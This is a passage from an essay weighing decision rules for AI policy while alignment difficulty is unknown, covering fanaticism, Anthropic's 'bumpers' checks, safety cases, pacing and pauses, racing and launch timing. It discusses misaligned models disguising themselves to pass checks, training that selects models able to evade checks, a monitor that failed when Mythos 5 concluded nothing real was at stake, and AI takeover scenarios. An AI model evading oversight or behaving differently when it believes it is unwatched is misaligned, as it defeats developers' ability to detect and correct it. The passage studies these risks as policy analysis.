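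Mogensen is inclined to think the usual conclusions about priorities are true, and he admits that his view of how widely reasonable probabilities range rests on intuition. But he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports those conclusions without understating the uncertainty.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Expected value can also mislead people even when they know the probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine God giving a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and makes them only 0.1 per cent less likely, so each looks like a very good deal. After 693 swaps, the person has an even chance of getting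 the extra years. The person goes on to make 50,000 swaps, is left with a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 more years, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about such choices must have one of three unattractive features:

- It may be reckless. However good a certain outcome is, people should give it up for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
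- It may be timid. At some point, people may refuse a tiny increase in risk, however much they stand to gain.
- It may break the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is reckless. An upper limit leads to timidity instead. Beckstead and Thomas, like MacAskill and Assadi, find it especially hard to believe that badness has a limit. They also show that someone who is unsure which theory is right, and who takes an expected value across theories, will end up reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory.

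Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. In a summary's simplified version of his main case, a $2,000 donation can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of creating an astronomical number of blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences than choosing the research. People who avoid it must turn down swaps that look excellent, as the dying person would have to at some point. They must also treat similar choices inconsistently or care absurdly about tiny differences in probability. Their choices will depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. And they will often fail to rank two gambles even though they know how they would rank them if they learned more.

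There may be a middle position. According to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should prefer a view that permits such gambles but doesn't require them. MacAskill told the symposium that he finds the consequences of both sides very troubling. He called the whole subject "a mess" and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

This debate matters less if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 or 10 per cent. You don't have to be a fanatic to leave a building with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing. One person's contribution could still be tiny, but the benefit doesn't have to be astronomical to justify it. If 10,000 people together reduced the chance that AI kills everyone from 10 to 9 per cent, each would reduce it by one in a million on average. With about 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to each person saving 8,000 lives,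 without counting anybody in the future.

Tiny probabilities become a problem again if someone claims that the distant future makes alignment far more important than *everything* else. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Bostrom gets this result by giving a 1 per cent chance to estimates of the future population that include space settlement and digital minds. People who reject recklessness can ignore this calculation and still have a strong reason to prevent a 10 per cent risk of everyone dying.

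### What if survival would be bad?

Most calculations of the value of survival assume that future lives will be good on average. Kruus cites one by Greaves and MacAskill, in which 10^14 more people will live, so reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. If future lives were bad on average, the same reduction would amount to adding a million bad lives.

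Kruus doubts that anyone can extend today's trends over thousands or millions of years. Some of these trends are reasons to expect a good future, and Kruus grants them for the sake of argument: people live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and many societies now give moral weight to people they once excluded. Kruus also borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will only discover later.

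Popper's argument doesn't rule out all predictions about the far future. Although people can't predict a discovery in detail, they can predict that an extinct species won't make any. If AI lets a ruler lock in his values, the far future might be easier to predict than the next century. Still, Kruus is right that nobody has a tested method for forecasting how good life will be in a million years.

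If people knew nothing about the far future, they would have no reason to think a good future more likely than an equally bad one, so its expected value would be zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth doing mainly for the sake of people alive now or in the near future, and Kruus calculates that it would be less cost-effective than certain global health charities. With partial ignorance, the result depends on the numbers. Suppose that a surviving civilisation will be worth either 100 or −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The table shows the gain from making survival one percentage point more likely, and the gain from making a bad future 1 per cent less bad if people survive.

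| Chance that the future is good if people survive | Gain from survival | Gain from less suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Preventing suffering helps in every row, although it is worth less to an optimist. Survivors might change course if they saw that things were going badly, which nobody can do after extinction. This is a reason to favour survival when in doubt, but it depends on the people in charge wanting to change course.

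Doubts about whether the future will be good weaken the case for asteroid defence more than the case for alignment. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, whereas an AI takeover would leave one controlled by AI, so the value of alignment depends on how that civilisation compares with one controlled by humans. If human control leads to a future worth −10 and an AI takeover to one worth −50, alignment is still worth 40. But if the AI's future would be worth 0, perhaps because it contained no conscious beings, preserving human control would make things worse.

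### Four ways to choose

The following example uses invented numbers to compare four decision rules. Alignment might be easy, hard or infeasible, and the world can proceed at full speed, proceed slowly or stop. The best feasible future is worth 100, and an AI takeover that leaves nothing of value is worth 0.

| Policy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Alignment is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
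| Proceed | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Proceed slowly | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Stop | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Going slowly is slightly worse if alignment is easy, because the benefits come later. It helps a lot if alignment is hard, and it gives people some chance of noticing in time if alignment is infeasible. Stopping leads to a modest future without superintelligence in every case. Three forecasters disagree about whether alignment is easy, hard or infeasible.

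| Forecaster | Chance that alignment is easy, hard, infeasible | Expected value of proceeding | Of proceeding slowly | Of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50%, 40%, 10% | 54 | 70 | 30 |
| Moderate | 30%, 40%, 30% | 34 | 54 | 30 |
| Pessimist | 5%, 15%, 80% | 6.5 | 21.5 | 30 |

To use *expected value*, people have to pick one set of probabilities. They should proceed slowly if they pick the moderate's and stop if they pick the pessimist's.

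Under a *worst-case* rule, people choose the policy whose worst result is best. The worst results are 0 for proceeding, 10 for proceeding slowly and 30 for stopping, so they should stop. Mogensen discusses a related rule, which compares the lowest expected value that any reasonable probabilities give each policy. Under this rule, too, they should stop. He objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. People who follow this second rule may even have to pay to avoid free information.

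The *smallest-regret* rule is to choose the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much less people get than they would have got from the best policy for the world they turn out to live in. If alignment is easy, the regret from stopping is 70, because people get 30 and could have had 100. The greatest possible regret is 50 for proceeding, 20 for proceeding slowly and 70 for stopping, so under this rule people should proceed slowly. But adding an irrelevant option can change the answer. Suppose someone suggests a fourth policy, worth 90 if alignment is infeasible and nothing otherwise. The greatest possible regret from proceeding slowly rises to 80, while that from stopping stays at 70. The rule now favours stopping over proceeding slowly, even though neither policy has changed and people wouldn't choose the new one.

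The *maximality rule* lets people use all three forecasts at once. On every forecast, proceeding slowly has a higher expected value than proceeding at full speed, so they should reject full speed. They may either proceed slowly or stop, because the forecasters disagree about which is better. This freedom can leave them worse off. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Under the maximality rule, people may turn down each bet when it is offered, even though taking both would guarantee them $5. Similarly, a government that could choose again every year might switch between proceeding slowly and stopping until it had lost the benefits of both.

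All four rules favour proceeding slowly over proceeding at full speed, but this result depends on the invented numbers. If a fourth forecaster thought alignment was 80 per cent likely to be easy and 10 per cent likely to be hard, that forecaster's expected value would be 81 for proceeding at full speed and 79 for proceeding slowly, so the maximality rule would allow all three policies. The result also depends on the assumption that slowing down gives people more time to work on alignment. If it only let a more reckless rival get ahead, proceeding slowly could be the worst choice in every world.

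How people value a future without superintelligence can matter more than which rule they use. With the original three forecasters, all four rules favour proceeding slowly if stopping is worth less than 10 and stopping if it is worth more than 70, so the choice of rule matters only between those values. Two people who agree on every probability and use the same rule could therefore still choose different policies. Someone content with common-sense utopia might put the value of stopping above 70, while someone who hopes to fill billions of galaxies would put it very close to 0.

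## What should be done while the difficulty of alignment is unknown?

Companies and governments have to act before forecasters agree on how hard alignment is. They need policies that do tolerably well across the whole range of difficulty, with burdens they would still accept if alignment turned out to be easy.

### From steam engine to impossible

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, described three kinds of world. In the optimistic kind, existing training methods are largely enough to make AI safe. In the intermediate kind, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a big scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic kind, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Later that year Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, charted how hard making AI safe might be. The levels were trivial, as hard as inventing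 the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as settling whether P equals NP (a computer science problem open since 1971), and impossible.

The kind of work alignment needs depends on which of these comparisons is right. Inventors improved steam engines by tinkering for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of heat. Apollo's engineers knew the physics they needed but had to organise hundreds of thousands of people. More money might not help much with P versus NP, because nobody knows which approach would work.

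The chart shows how much work alignment needs, but not the consequences of failure. When a steam engine's boiler burst, it killed people nearby, and other engineers learned from the wreck. Alignment could be no harder than the steam engine and still end in disaster if a fault that a little tinkering could have fixed first appeared in a system able to take over. A developer in a hurry could also skip easy alignment work.

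### Keep mistakes correctable

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to catch and correct misalignment in the first AI systems with the abilities of human experts, much as bumpers in a bowling alley help a badly aimed ball still hit some pins. Under this plan, developers train a model and examine it with half a dozen or more largely independent checks, such as reading its internal computations and provoking it to misbehave. If a check reveals signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model when the checks reveal no such signs, and keep monitoring it. If they keep failing in the same way, they should change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

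The plan works only if developers get a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and if such a model is very probably aligned. Both conditions depend on how hard alignment is. In this invented example, aligned models always pass the checks, and developers retrain until a model passes.

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Average number of attempts | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
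|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 7 | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 17 | 83% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91 | 9% |

Checks that work well when alignment is easy let through mostly disguised failures when it is hard. But developers can learn from their failures how hard alignment is likely to be. Ten failures in a row would happen about 54 per cent of the time if alignment is hard (the third row) but only about 0.06 per cent of the time if it is easy (the first row). A developer who has failed ten times should therefore put much less trust in a pass on the eleventh attempt.

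The real situation could be worse, because developers change the training each time a check raises an alarm and may end up selecting a model that evades the checks. Anthropic thinks that with excellent versions of all the checks it lists, developers could plausibly repeat this process thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions might be too many.

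Checks meant to correct an AI system can also fail along with it, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The proposed remedy is to have researchers who know all the checks try to build a deliberately misaligned model that gets past them. Success would show that the checks need work, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Anthropic also expects the plan to become unreliable for systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, and hopes that human-level AI will be doing much of the research by then.

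Staged deployment is another way to keep mistakes small. Suppose a fault shows up in one conversation in 100,000. If a developer first releases the model to 1,000 people who each have ten conversations a day, it will appear after about ten days on average, before millions of people depend on the model. This works for faults that appear often and do limited damage. It doesn't work for a model that misbehaves only once it has more power. A limited public release also doesn't protect against what a model does inside the company that built it.

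Regulators in aviation and nuclear power often ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof is then on the developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, moves in this direction by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

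OpenAI suggests setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure but a rough guide to danger, because two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in what they can do after further training or with better tools.

A strict demand for safety cases would also conflict with the bumpers plan. Its supporters admit that it largely gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence. They expect to understand early AGI about as well as engineers now understand machine learning, which is less well than they understand aircraft. A regulator who insisted on aviation standards would therefore refuse permission. Refusing might be right, but for now, requiring safety cases to meet a high standard would slow AI down.

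### Buy time

Extra time helps only if people have something useful to do with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so in his view studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues for this because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

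The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

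Amodei followed this in November with an outline for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the proposal would require companies to assess the risks of training and using models internally, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. It would also allow training or deployment to be blocked if capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety.

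Anthropic has started with smaller measures. It plans to try a 14-day wait, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay, and called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

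These waits might slow progress by less than their length suggests, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If work stopped during the wait, and a new generation of models takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait would make the cycle about 12 per cent longer and a 75-day wait about 63 per cent longer.

A company that slows down alone can't give the world much more time. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year, the rival reaches the same point only three months later than the leader would have. OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on 22 November for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

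OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If Musk is right, the most dangerous uses of AI could continue inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued to release frontier models, on the grounds that they are slowing down rather than stopping, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public.

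Governments have been less receptive. President Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Chip controls may therefore make a slowdown more acceptable to Washington and less acceptable to Beijing. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but that could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

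Others think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to manage the transition. If alignment is as hard as P versus NP, a few extra months wouldn't help much, and a long halt would be the only one of these policies with a good chance of working.

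Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would be more reassuring if Anthropic had said what evidence would change its mind, since its investors would lose a great deal if it stopped.

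### The case against racing

The usual argument against slowing down is that a rival would win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace it to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it alone gives a country a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and other countries are racing or soon will be. If all four hold, racing can look like the best choice whatever the rival does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

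These numbers leave out the danger that racing creates for the winner. Less time for safety work makes an AI takeover more likely, and countries that expect a rival's AGI to dominate them have a reason to start a war before it is finished. The figures below adapt the example to show one country's payoff if each country that races lowers *both* countries' payoffs by 1.5 through these risks.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
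|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −1.5 |
| **Race** | 2.5 | −1 |

With these numbers, a country should now race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race too. So inspections, incident hotlines and outside evaluators could change what is in a country's own interest, even if neither government becomes more generous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own conduct influences what its rivals do. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else.

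A better argument for racing is that slowing AI down might also slow alignment research, because researchers need capable systems to study and future systems may do much of the research themselves. Amodei made the same point about the past in his remark about bacteria. But this is a reason to reach a useful level of capability and then stop there for a while, since developers who rush on to the next generation miss much of what they could have learned from the last.

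### What a year of delay costs

Delaying AI would postpone any great benefits it might bring, and how much that matters depends mostly on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that if all future lives count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A civilisation that could last a billion years loses only 1 per cent of its time by starting ten million years late. On this view, almost any delay that reduces existential risk is worthwhile.

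The answer is very different if only people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If aligned AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it saves at least as many people by making a catastrophe less likely. The table shows how much the delay would have to reduce the risk.

| Risk that AI kills everyone if people launch it now | Reduction needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the original risk |
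|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.08% |

Amodei's extra year or two passes this test easily if the risk is 10 per cent and the extra time would halve that risk. A two-year delay would cause the deaths of about 1.5 per cent of people now alive and save about 5 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, the same delay would cause more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the risk completely. If aligned AI would prevent only half of all deaths, delay would cause about half as many.

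Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), this time counting only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases average life expectancy as long as

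(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so it is worth accepting any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later, when it is safer. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year from ordinary causes, and let *g* be the share of the remaining AI risk that a year of safety work removes. When the risk is *p*, waiting another year saves about *g* × *p* of the population and loses about *m* × (1 − *p*). People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to about *m*/(*m* + *g*), and then launch.

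Bostrom's fuller model also accounts for how good life is and how much people care about the distant future. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly. An earlier launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom is too impatient about short delays because he assumes that everybody has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match the average of 40 remaining years. That annual chance, *m*, is 2.5 per cent, more than three times the 0.75 per cent implied by his own figure for daily deaths, because most people die when they are old. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula implies launching at a risk of 20 per cent if *m* is 2.5 per cent, but waiting until the risk is about 7 per cent if *m* is 0.75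 per cent.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the actual system, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. People would also test the system during the pause, launching early if it kept passing and late if it kept failing. He assumes that tests can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

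This suggestion works only if researchers can study AGI safely before deploying it. If the system could already take over from inside the laboratory, the pause would begin after the first attempt at alignment that had to succeed. The case for hurrying towards AGI therefore depends on AGI being weak enough, or contained well enough, for people to survive its faults. The case for pausing once AGI arrives is stronger, because researchers would have the most to learn then.

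Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Work could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computer chips could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. The risk of poor timing, among others, is also a reason to tie the pause to test results rather than to a fixed date.

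Safety research can also increase the danger by making people more willing to launch risky systems. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Suppose a ruler will launch superintelligence only if the risk is below 40 per cent. A discovery that reduces the risk from 50 to 30 per cent would lead him to launch, raising the world's actual risk from 0 to 30 per cent. Alignment research helps more reliably if it is combined with limits on who may launch which systems.

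The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in the present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as a case for accelerating AI, and at 58 he fears that the race towards superintelligence may kill him before he is 65. But pausing is optimal in many of the cases Bostrom models, and Bostrom says in the preface to a forum version that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors. He had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it out. His two papers therefore don't contradict each other. They show that someone who cares only about people now alive might wait a few years for a safer launch, while someone who counts every future life might wait millions of years.

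### Leave choices open

Delaying superintelligence would lead to few deaths if medicine had already stopped most people from ageing. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because the last 45 years would be only a tenth as dangerous. Such medicine might come from specialised AI that is too limited to take over, so people may be able to save lives soon without rushing superintelligence.

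Ord proposes a much longer wait in *The Precipice*. He thinks humanity should first make itself safe from existential risks and then begin a "long reflection", in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible on a large scale. In the meantime they could cure diseases and end poverty, but they would put off decisions such as how to settle other galaxies. If civilisation can last a billion years, a thousand years of reflection takes up one-millionth of that time, so it is worthwhile if it improves the result by more than about one part in a million.

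Getting everyone to wait would be difficult. If one group sent out spacecraft during the reflection, it could claim the galaxies before the others had finished thinking, so the lock-in paradox applies here too. People might also reflect for a thousand years and still disagree.

MacAskill's viatopia also keeps many futures open, but it doesn't require everybody to join in one long deliberation or stop all expansion in the meantime. For example, people could let a settlement use a star system for a century without giving its founders permanent ownership. The arrangement would still need enforcement, but a mistake in it would be easier to correct.

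A long reflection and a viatopia both require humans to be in control, so they can't replace alignment or a halt. They matter now mainly because some ways of preventing an AI takeover, such as a pause enforced by constant surveillance, would make them harder to reach. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Expiry dates like those Forethought suggests for global institutions would reduce both dangers, but would also make an agreement easier to break up.

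The ability to stop AI training is worth having at every level of difficulty on Olah's chart. If alignment is trivial, outside evaluators and a legal power to block training cost some money and perhaps delay development by a few months. If it is as hard as the Apollo programme, they give researchers time to finish. If it is impossible, people will need them to prevent the system from being built at all. Legislation takes time, so governments would have to create that power before they know whether they will need it.
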